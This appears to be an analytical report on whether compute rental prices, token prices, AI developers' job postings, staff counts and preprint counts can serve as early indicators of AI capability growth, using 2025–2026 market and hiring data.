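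*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports a forecaster's attempt at this for AI capabilities in general. In each of five fields, including mathematics and video, the forecaster named one task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance, then scored all ten in August. A set this small can reveal only large errors. If the estimates were right and the tasks independent, all five easier tasks would succeed about a third of the time, so that result would be little evidence of error. Three or more of the harder five would succeed only about 6% of the time, so that result would be fair evidence that the forecaster was too cautious. The evidence would be weaker if a single new model accounted for all of those successes.

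## Compute prices

Some indexes of the price of computing power update every hour, more often than almost any other candidate indicator. Developers need computing power to train and run AI models, so its price could give early information about what models will be able to do.

### What the prices cover

Compute is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most developers use for AI. The main sellers are "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and "neoclouds" (smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips). Most published prices are for Nvidia chips, especially the H100 and the newer B200.

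A customer who rents a chip on demand pays a listed hourly price and can stop at any time. Interruptible or "spot" rental usually costs less because the provider may take the chip back at short notice. Under a contract, the customer commits to months or years and often pays part in advance. Customers who want only a model's output pay by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

The financial data company S&P Global began publishing daily compute prices in December 2026, as 吳 reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026). The 16 price series cover on-demand and interruptible use of four Nvidia chips, with each price given per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

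Compute prices depend heavily on contract length. *Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), reported that data-centre companies earned about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity on contracts of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. The figures come from different companies, so contract length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an index that mixes contract lengths could move a lot just because the mix changed.

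The amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the chip, and a B200 does much more work in an hour than an H100. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, describes two attempts at a standard unit. One is an hour of an H100 at a common level of numerical precision, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. The other, which a Chinese company already uses for billing, is an hour at 312 trillion operations per second. Any fixed conversion rate is a simplification because the relative value of two chips depends on the task. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the newest systems are best for running many large models, while the H100 can still be the best value for training.

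### Why rents might signal capability

The argument that rents signal capability growth has three premises:

1. Rents rise when demand for computing power rises.
2. Demand rises because developers are planning more training, or because customers are getting more value from AI.
3. More training, and the revenue from more valuable use, lead to more capable models.

GPU rental prices should be informative even about the biggest developers, which own their chips or lease them for years. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of how to supply data centres with electricity, gives a good argument for this. A cloud company that also develops AI divides its chips between its own work and paying customers. It keeps a chip if another hour of its own work is worth more than the rent, and otherwise rents the chip out. The rent should therefore equal the value of the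 last GPU-hour the company keeps for itself, which the study puts at $2.40 for an H100.

If that is right, a rise in rents shows that computing power has become more valuable inside these companies, where outsiders have almost no data. This holds only if companies can move chips freely between internal and external use, and if rents adjust when demand does. Rents also reflect only the value of a company's least important hour of computing. A company could double its main training run with chips it reserved two years ago, and that value might hardly change.

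### How an index is built

No central exchange records GPU rentals, so an index maker has to assemble a price from scattered sources. SemiAnalysis, for example, collects prices every hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, reduces them to one price per provider, and takes an average that gives hyperscalers more weight (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

An average of whatever prices were available would be unreliable. Suppose an index gives a weight of 50% to a hyperscaler charging $4.00, 30% to a neocloud charging $2.50 and 20% to a marketplace charging $2.00. The index is $3.15. If the hyperscaler's price fails to load one hour, the weighted average of the other two is $2.30, so the index appears to fall 27% even though no provider has changed its price. SemiAnalysis avoids this by carrying a provider's last accepted price forward for a limited time. It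 also rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step.

These precautions suit people who need a steady reference price, but they may delay an early warning. A real overnight doubling in one provider's price can look like a data error, and the index may leave it out. For the H100, SemiAnalysis also includes contract prices from surveys and blends in each new result gradually, so a sudden rise in contract prices would appear gradual. It doesn't publish its weights or its limit on price jumps, and it may revise them. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the index or confirm that next year's readings will be comparable to today's.

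### The shortage of early 2026

SemiAnalysis's history of H100 prices includes a useful test of the premise that rental prices rise with demand. The ranges below run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Month | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| December 2025 | 2.81 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 |
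| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Between October and March, the midpoint of the one-year contract price range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite index fell by about 1%. The composite therefore did not reflect one of the sharpest shortages the market had seen.

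SemiAnalysis explains that on-demand providers usually set a fixed price and change it only occasionally, so when demand grows, they run out of chips before they raise the price. If a provider has 100 chips at $3 an hour and demand rises from 80 chips to 95 and then to 140, the price may stay at $3 throughout, and customers end up 40 chips short. Economists call this rationing. The chips stay with whoever already has them, and SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand chips were refusing to give them up.

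SemiAnalysis concludes that utilisation, the share of chips in use, is a better fast signal of demand for on-demand compute than price is. In the example, utilisation would have risen from 80% to 95% before any customer was turned away. Once utilisation reaches 100%, it no longer shows how severe a shortage is, so waiting times and advance bookings become more useful. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

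SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that posted prices are inadequate. Its own table still supports that claim, since the on-demand range did not change in the four months before supplies ran out. Contract prices showed the shortage when the hourly series did not, but they are updated much less often, because SemiAnalysis surveys its more than 100 buyers and sellers once a month.

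### Disagreement between indexes

Measures of the same chip's rental price can differ considerably. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.74 index had fallen 1.8% in a week but risen 4.6% in 30 days, so the direction of the trend depended on the period measured.

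The two measures use different data and cover different periods, so the 29% gap between them is only a rough comparison. Such gaps matter a great deal to anyone who sets an alarm at a fixed price, because the choice of index could decide whether the alarm goes off. They matter less to someone who follows a single index over time, provided its method stays the same.

### The forward curve

Rental contracts also contain information about future prices. If a one-month contract costs $3.00 an hour and a two-month contract costs $3.20, the second month implicitly costs 2 × $3.20 − $3.00 = $3.40 an hour. Repeating this calculation for longer contracts gives a forward curve, a set of implied prices for future dates. Silicon Data, which sells compute price indexes, publishes such a curve, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the curve represents the industry's "collective expectation" of on-demand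 prices.

A forward price, however, is only partly a forecast. Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026) cites research on electricity forwards, which are a good comparison because a GPU-hour, like a unit of electricity, is lost if nobody uses it. A trader can store oil and sell it next year, which ties today's price to the price for later delivery. Nobody can store computing time, so its forward price depends on what people expect and on how much buyers and sellers will pay to avoid risk. A neocloud that needs a signed contract to get a loan may accept a low price, while a start-up afraid of running out of chips may pay more than it expects on-demand rental to cost.

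In October 2025 the typical one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70, well below the on-demand range of $2.20 to $3.00. Someone who treated the contract price purely as a forecast would have predicted a steep fall in on-demand prices, but a year later the index of completed rentals was $2.74.

Futures markets may eventually produce better forecasts by attracting more traders. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and Silicon Data announced contracts that each cover 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one chip's time. A rival exchange announced its own plan in September. More trading would also give people a reason to influence the underlying indexes, and the US futures regulator is already concerned about manipulation.

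### Price changes with other causes

Tighter supply caused part of the early-2026 rise in rents. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for roughly four and five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects. As a result, fewer chips came onto the market. A shortage like this would tend to slow AI development, but it raises rents just as a burst of new training would.

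A cryptocurrency called Pearl caused a more unusual disturbance in GPU rental prices. Its promoters claimed that people could "mine" it by running useful AI calculations. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that the main mining program appeared to multiply random numbers and do no AI work. In the two weeks after its release in May 2026, rents for budget GPUs on one marketplace rose by 38%, and utilisation rose from 57% to 94%.

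To separate the effect of mining from general growth in demand, Basu compared budget chips with data-centre chips, which miners used much less. Rents for data-centre chips rose by about 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to mining. This assumes that rents for both would otherwise have risen equally, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Utilisation can mislead in the same way as price, since neither measures what the chips are used for.

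Credit affects both the supply of chips for rent and the demand for them. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than their operations bring in. Data-centre developers are borrowing more as a result. Many lenders will only finance a project if a large cloud company guarantees the income, according to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, and those companies can guarantee only a limited amount. If credit became scarce, fewer new chips would arrive, which might raise rents, but AI start-ups would also have less money to rent chips, which would push rents down. The net effect is hard to predict, and neither a rise nor a fall in rents would be strong evidence of what existing models can do.

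Government rules can also affect rents. A company barred from importing advanced chips can often still rent them remotely from a data centre in another country, and a new US rule addressed this practice in November 2026. If a rule shuts out some customers, the chips they were renting return to the market and rents fall, even though no model has become less capable. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus at around that time. The rule is one possible cause, and new data centres or weaker demand are others.

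### What the demand is for

Even when demand pushes rents up, it may come from people using existing models. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the early-2026 surge to such use, especially of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about three months. Other demand came from image and video generators and from open models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips.

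In that account, rents rose because models had become good enough to be worth using, so people wanted more computing power. Higher revenue may then pay for the next model, but rents would still have risen only after the capability gain that started the process. METR published its Opus 4.6 result 15 days after the model's release, so a monthly rent survey is unlikely to show a gain sooner.

The largest training runs may barely affect short-term rental prices for AI chips. SemiAnalysis finds that AI developers dominate contracts of four to five years, which typically cover 50 or 100 megawatts or more. A hundred megawatts is enough for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Developers agree to these contracts well before they use the chips, so the price of a one-year contract may not change at all when a training run begins.

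The markets aren't completely separate. Developers have been renting extra chips on shorter contracts and renewing old ones, which keeps those chips away from other customers. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive measure of scarcity because they absorb this overflow demand. But overflow depends on how well a developer planned. A company that anticipated its needs could train a much stronger model without renting extra chips, while one that underestimated demand for its chatbot might rent thousands.

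The longer price record does not support a simple rule that falling rents signal slowing progress. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index fell 58%, from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, while METR's time horizon doubled about five times on its estimated trend. Rents were also falling when progress accelerated around 2024, the most important turning point so far. The midpoint of the one-year contract range dropped 29% between the first and last quarters of that year.

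An H100 loses value as better chips appear, so the informative quantity may be the difference between its actual rent and the rent expected for a chip of that age. The middle of the price range for one-year contracts fell by about 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025. Had that trend continued, a contract would have cost about $1.54 in March 2026. The actual figure was $2.35, about 50% higher.

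This adjusted signal is better, and it would have given a clear alarm in early 2026. It still wouldn't have flagged the 2024 acceleration unless rents were falling more slowly than expected at the time. They were falling faster than the average for the whole period. The trend also includes data from after 2024, which nobody had then. A fair test would need the depreciation forecasts that owners made at each date.

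### Token prices

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a daily average price for model output across many providers. The change in token prices depends heavily on how one adjusts for quality, although these prices might seem closer to capability than chip prices are. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and a new model, twice as capable on some scale, also launches at $10. An index that follows each model's own price records no change, although the price of a unit of capability has halved.

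Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared both methods using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell about 7% a year when measured by following individual models, and about 40% a year when measured by an index adjusted for capability, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The average listed price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the entire adjusted fall came from better models.

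The index uses benchmark scores as an input, so it cannot show capability growth earlier than the scores do. Half of the total adjusted fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models entered the market, so the index moves at about the same time as releases.

It also shares the benchmarks' weaknesses. Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the scale showed patterns consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it greatly reduced the estimated price fall under two of the three statistical treatments. Zhu could not establish from the data that the quality-adjusted cost of completing a whole task had fallen at all. That may only be because the data were limited, since Zhu took the token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 and applied them to every earlier month.

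The adjusted index did not fall from January to July 2026. Token prices fell steeply later in the year, as Phillips (2026) describes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic drove them down while GPU rents rose. People use both prices to measure AI demand, so an analyst could have reported a boom based on GPU rents or a slump based on token prices.

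The two movements are compatible because more efficient models and software produce more tokens from the same chip:

revenue per GPU-hour = tokens per GPU-hour × price per token

If the price per token halves while output per GPU-hour triples, each hour earns 50% more and the provider can afford a higher GPU rent. Phillips takes the divergence between token prices and GPU rents as a sign that AI companies' finances are getting worse. That may be true, but the two prices can't establish it without data on efficiency. The divergence does suggest that neither price measures capability. A price war, for example, can cut a model's price overnight without changing the model.

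Phillips also reports that AI use surged while growth in spending slowed sharply. An economist at Ramp, a business payments company, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most because cheap models could do much of the work. A spending-based indicator could therefore decline even as useful AI became more widely available.

### Prices and quantities

Prices become easier to interpret alongside quantities, such as the number of chips in use. The standard economic reasoning is as follows:

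| | Chips in use rise | Chips in use fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rents rise | Demand has probably grown | Supply has probably shrunk |
| Rents fall | Supply has probably grown | Demand has probably fallen |

The table helps interpret the long decline in H100 rental prices. Companies were installing chips quickly in 2024 and 2025, so falling rents probably reflected growing supply, which is consistent with faster progress. The table applies when one side of the market changes more than the other, but often both change at once, and rationing can keep rents flat while demand grows.

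Quantities are also closer than prices to what a developer needs for a large training run, but the totals come from slow or uncertain sources. Chip makers publish their sales quarterly, and the figures don't show which developer will use a chip or when someone will switch it on.

Plans for power capacity offer a longer lead. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt for an AI campus. A research firm owned by S&P Global estimates that running the AI servers expected to ship will require just over 60 gigawatts of additional capacity worldwide by the end of 2030. The estimates differ in period and scope, but a gap this large shows how much they depend on which projects companies are expected to finish.

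Satellite images can show what companies have built. Epoch AI has made estimates from such images, including one for a data centre at Horinger in China. An analyst can infer a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment and electrical connections, then divide by the power each chip needs. At SemiAnalysis's ratio for the GB300, a 200-megawatt site would hold about 96,000 chips. Errors multiply at each step, so if the estimates of power, chips per megawatt and computing power per chip are each 20% too low, the true total is almost twice the estimate. But construction is visible long before a site opens, and a developer can't easily hide a building the size of several football pitches. The method also covers companies that don't rent out chips.

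Better reference data may be on the way. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres in November 2026, with about 1,400 respondents. An annual survey is too slow to give a warning, but it could let researchers correct satellite estimates, as the CDC's figures let them correct Google's flu estimates.

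### Which targets rents can track

Rental prices are most useful for tracking how scarce computing power is for people who don't already have it. One-year contract prices, together with utilisation and advance bookings, could help nowcast commercial demand for AI with a lag of about a month. The shortage of early 2026 is good evidence for this, though both the prices and most of the explanation come from SemiAnalysis.

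Compute prices are not an established leading indicator of the growth rate of AI capability. They are most likely to be informative when contract prices rise above what the chip's age would predict while the number of chips in use is also growing. That would be a reason to ask developers what they are training, though the most likely answer might still be that customers are using an existing model more. The 2026 episode is only one case, and much of the demand behind it came from models already on sale.

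GPU rental prices are an even worse guide to dangerous capability, because the same GPU-hour can train a model to design pathogens or to recommend films. They should also carry almost no information about misuse or realised harm. A fraudster who sends a million AI-written messages uses a tiny part of the world's computing power, so a rise in such messages would not noticeably change the price of renting an H100.

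Signed long-term contracts and construction are more likely than the hourly price to give months of notice before a large increase in training, because a developer must secure the chips and the building first. The amount of notice will depend on construction delays and on how soon the developer uses the chips for training instead of serving customers.

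## Job postings and preprint counts

AI developers advertise publicly for many of their researchers, who publish some of what they find. Most research effort is visible only inside the company, but job adverts and papers give outsiders some evidence of it. They are easy to count, and new ones become public within days.

The main difficulty is that a fall in either measure can also be a sign of progress. More research hiring suggests faster progress as long as people do the research, but a fall in hiring may mean that AI has taken over the work. More papers suggest more research, but a developer with an especially valuable or dangerous result may decide not to publish it.

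### Where posting data come from

Some analysts collect job adverts directly from employers, often by querying the software behind a company's careers page. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which covers organisations that work on AI safety, takes every role from the employer's own hiring system. This avoids the bias of a job board whose editors choose what to list, but it leaves out employers that don't make their listings accessible. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of adverts at OpenAI and Anthropic, which provides the dated copies that a fair test of adverts as an indicator would need.

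Other collections cover the whole labour market. Indeed publishes indexes of the adverts on its large job site. Lightcast gathers adverts from many thousands of websites, removes duplicates and records the skills each employer wants. These sources suit questions about the wider economy, such as how many employers want staff who can use AI. They are less useful for tracking frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A few hundred adverts are a tiny share of a data set like the one in LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, which holds 77.8 million.

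Counts of the same company's job openings can differ widely between trackers. Veritone, a software company, counted 656 openings at OpenAI and 439 at Anthropic at the end of the first quarter of 2026. On 2 May, gentic.news' *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) counted 64 and 178. OpenAI was planning a large expansion at the time, so its openings probably didn't fall by 90% in about a month. The trackers probably include different roles or miss different pages. They also differ on which company has more openings. An analyst who switched from one tracker to the other could mistake the difference in their counts for a collapse in openings.

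### What the adverts have shown

The most detailed published analysis of frontier developers' job adverts is Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). They categorised the roles open in early March 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and compared the mix at OpenAI and Anthropic with a year earlier.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
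|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of that: helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

These shares are a poor measure of how much research the companies were doing. If a company keeps 50 research openings while its other openings grow from 300 to 650, research falls from 14% of the total to 7%, even though the company has cut no research openings. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's chip programme had 21 openings, or 3% of the company's listings, which implies roughly 700 listings, about 50 of them in research. Seven more research openings would raise the research share by about a percentage point.

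Adverts are more informative about new lines of work. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including an engineer to build imaging systems for a battery-powered portable product and a researcher to run models on the device itself. Denain and Hutcheson infer that OpenAI is developing something portable with a camera. They find adverts for existing products harder to interpret, because a new engineer might be extending an old feature or building a new one. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter, also predicted the device from OpenAI's hiring, but it mentioned recent leaks too, so adverts were not the only evidence.

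Some adverts are more directly relevant to future capability because they suggest which abilities a developer wants its next models to have. Anthropic was hiring people to build realistic settings in which models could practise long tasks, and OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods that use simulators and self-play. These adverts don't show whether the training will work.

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, applied the same approach to six Chinese companies. In one advert, ByteDance asked for expertise in Nvidia's software for running models, which is good evidence that it still uses Nvidia chips. In another, it favoured applicants who knew Chinese chips, which suggests that it is exploring alternatives. Neither advert shows how many chips of each kind the company has. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and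 Moonshot wanted someone to procure data centres. Adverts like these could direct an analyst to a site before satellite images show much there.

Small processing choices can change the results. Wu and colleagues found that US developers required an average of 5.5 years' experience and Chinese developers 1.6, counting adverts with no stated requirement as zero years. When they used only adverts that stated a figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 and the gap shrank from 3.9 years to 2.1.

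### Safety staffing

Job adverts for safety staff might be an early sign of the dangers a developer expects. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent AI misuse in areas such as explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams. OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company hires such experts to test its systems "before a model ever goes live". A sudden cluster of adverts in one field could therefore mean that a developer expects its next model to be more dangerous in that field.

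It could also mean that the company has more customers to police, or that its existing specialists have left. Vacancies show only unfilled posts, so a developer that has filled all its safety posts looks the same on a careers page as one that never created any. Anthropic told Axios that it already employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, a figure that can't be inferred from 32 openings.

### From an advert to a hire

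Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Even an accurate count of open adverts mixes two things:

open adverts = new adverts per month × average months each stays open

A company that posts 50 adverts a month and fills each in two months will have about 100 open at any time. If competition for staff doubles the time needed to fill a post, the count rises to 200 even though the company is hiring no faster. With a daily archive, an analyst can see when each advert appeared and disappeared, and can calculate the posting rate and the time adverts stay open separately.

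The date on a job advert can be later than the date the employer first advertised the role. On 21 January 2026, *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) described an Anthropic advert for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. On 18 March, *5 years of experience required* (Cyber Daily, 2026) reported that Anthropic had advertised this role on LinkedIn about a week before. Anthropic may have struggled to fill the post, reposted the advert or wanted a second person. Whatever the reason, an analyst who relied on the LinkedIn date would have placed the company's interest at least seven weeks too late, and one who counted both adverts might have counted one job twice.

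jobswithgpt, a tracker, warns that its own data can include duplicates. Matching adverts by title and employer removes some of them, but it can also merge separate vacancies with the same title. Companies often list one job in several cities, too. In their map of Chinese openings, Wu and colleagues dealt with this by giving each of *N* cities 1/*N* of the advert.

Employers sometimes advertise posts they have no immediate plan to fill. In *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren’t Real*, Bernard describes an applicant whom an advertising agency told to check back in two weeks and then in the summer. A company might advertise such posts to build a list of candidates, and some may also do it to mislead rivals.

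Counts of job adverts cover junior and specialist recruitment fairly well, but they can miss the people most likely to change a developer's research, because companies usually approach such people directly. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists recruits of this kind, including co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and Microsoft's head of AI platforms. Contracts can also delay a move's effect. Fortune (2025) mentions reports that Google DeepMind was barring some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months.

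### When fewer researchers mean faster progress

The number of researchers on staff is a better measure of research effort than the number of vacancies, but public figures usually cover the whole company. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is a doubling roughly every eight months. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 people during 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell AI to businesses. A rise in either company's total could therefore come mostly from sales hiring.

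Comparisons between companies are rougher still. Epoch AI's *AI companies* compiles staff counts from company statements and press reports. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, so it leaves out many support staff of the kind it includes for OpenAI.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking researchers separately from product, legal and marketing staff. They say a decline in the number of researchers could be a sign of automation, since AI might allow a few people to do work that once needed many. But they expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation. While people still have to do some of the work, such as choosing research directions, a developer may want more researchers because AI makes each of them more productive. The number of researchers could therefore rise for some time before it falls.

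A simple example with invented figures shows how badly this can distort an indicator. In it, "output per researcher" includes the work that AI does.

| Situation | Researchers | Output per researcher | Total research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do nearly all the work | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| AI assists, and the company expands | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| AI replaces half the researchers | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
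| A slump halves the staff instead | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

A headcount of 1,000 is compatible with three levels of effort, the highest ten times the lowest. A change in headcount is also ambiguous. A fall from 2,000 to 1,000 could mean that effort rose 150% because AI is replacing researchers, or that it fell 50% because the company is in a slump.

The public figures for late 2026 look most like the second row. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing as a plan built around using AI to improve AI, but Anthropic's total staff was still growing quickly. The number of researchers could have fallen while the total rose, but there is no sign of this in the published figures.

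### Telling automation from a slump

Chan and colleagues list several reasons other than automation why the number of researchers might fall, including funding cycles, labour market conditions and changes of strategy. To separate these from automation, an analyst needs a second data series. The best candidate is how much computing power a developer uses to run its own AI agents on research. If AI is replacing researchers, that use should rise as staff numbers fall, whereas a company short of money would be more likely to cut both.

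Some evidence of this kind is already public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. But a price cut would lower this value even if researchers used the agents just as much, and a wasteful agent would raise it without doing more research.

Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with the computing power that serves customers, which helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. But if customers leave in a slump and internal use stays the same, the ratio of the two rises and looks like automation, so an analyst should also check that internal use has grown in absolute terms.

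Spending on computing relative to staff has a similar problem. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, so computing made up 74% of the total for the two. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't measure how far Anthropic has automated research. Personnel costs also depend partly on the company's share price, because stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of their increase over the year. A slump that lowered the share price could make new stock awards cheaper and raise computing's percentage, just as automation would.

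Comparing a developer's hiring with the wider job market can help show whether a drop in research hiring reflects automation or a slump. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that technology hiring had stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level, while engineering had held up better than nearly every other function at the largest companies. If a developer's research hiring fell along with its sales and marketing hiring, and rivals were also cutting back on hiring, a slump would be the more likely explanation. Automation would become more plausible if only research hiring fell while revenue grew.

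One could also wait to see whether the developer's models keep improving, but waiting gives up the early warning. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own measures are lagging indicators too.

### What a count of papers measures

Preprints are papers that researchers make public before, or instead of, formal journal review. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free online repository that also covers physics, mathematics and other fields. By late 2024 it was receiving about 24,000 new papers a month. Volunteer moderators check that a paper belongs there but don't referee it, so it usually appears within a few days.

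The number of preprints depends on how many researchers there are, how many papers each one writes, and what proportion of those papers they post. Only the number of researchers roughly tracks research effort. A group that splits one project into three preprints triples its contribution to the count without doing more research.

Topic share is the proportion of papers on one subject. It doesn't change when all subjects grow at the same rate, so a growing share of papers on AI agents, for instance, is better evidence of a shift in interest than a growing number. Papers need to be classified carefully, because authors also adopt fashionable words for work they were already doing.

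Neither measure would register the appearance of a new method. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, but it added only one paper to that month's total. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the design, about a year later. Someone who had noticed other groups taking up the transformer would have had useful early warning, but thousands of other methods appeared around then and most of them led nowhere. Counting the independent groups that build on a method helps to screen out the failures, but it shortens the warning time.

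### How language models inflated the count

Language models have weakened the link between paper counts and effort. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tracked 168,553 authors on three preprint servers from January 2022 to July 2024. They inferred from the wording of abstracts when each author had started using a language model. Compared with authors who had not started, those who had increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences.

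If half of arXiv's authors raised their output by 36.2% and the rest did not change, the total would rise by 18% with no additional researchers. The effect on arXiv was 37.7% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, but 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. A comparison of national paper counts could therefore show Asia gaining about 11% on the English-speaking world because writing in English had become easier.

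These estimates may be too high. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of AI in academic publishing, explains that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper makes authors whose output is already rising more likely to count as new users of AI. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of papers would have a 5% chance of flagging an author who writes one paper in a given period, but a 40% chance of flagging at least one paper by an author who writes ten. The review reports simulations and placebo tests that found similar increases even when language models had no effect.

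The criticism makes the size of the effect uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero. AI has changed how people write papers. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from word frequencies that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI by late November 2026. The two mathematics figures aren't directly comparable, because the first estimates how much text was altered and the second counts papers whose authors disclosed any kind of AI help.

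Different rates of AI adoption also distort topic shares. Suppose two fields each produce 1,000 papers a month, and authors in one begin writing 36% more. That field's share rises from 50% to 58% even though interest in it has not changed. Comparing topics within one field is safer than comparing computer science with mathematics, because authors in the same field probably use AI to a similar extent.

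A change in arXiv's rules has pushed the count down. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. The section had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and said that language models had made such papers quick to write. The count can therefore fall even if researchers do as much work as before. A series that spans the change should exclude reviews and position papers from the earlier years too.

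### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

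At arXiv's late-2024 rate, 722 papers would be about 3% of one month's total, but they would more than triple the count in a branch of mathematics that normally produces 300 papers a month. If a developer posts its papers only on its own website, they won't appear in arXiv counts.

The unit of counting matters too. There were almost two manuscripts for every problem, so counting papers instead of problems would make the output look nearly twice as large. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Counting only those papers would have given a total of about 325.

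Before 2026, a jump of 722 papers would have meant that hundreds of people had moved into a field, since a mathematician might write two a year. This jump came from OpenAI running one model on a long list of problems and publishing the results together. The proofs were excellent evidence of what the model could do, but OpenAI chose the release date, so it was a poor guide to when the model gained that ability.

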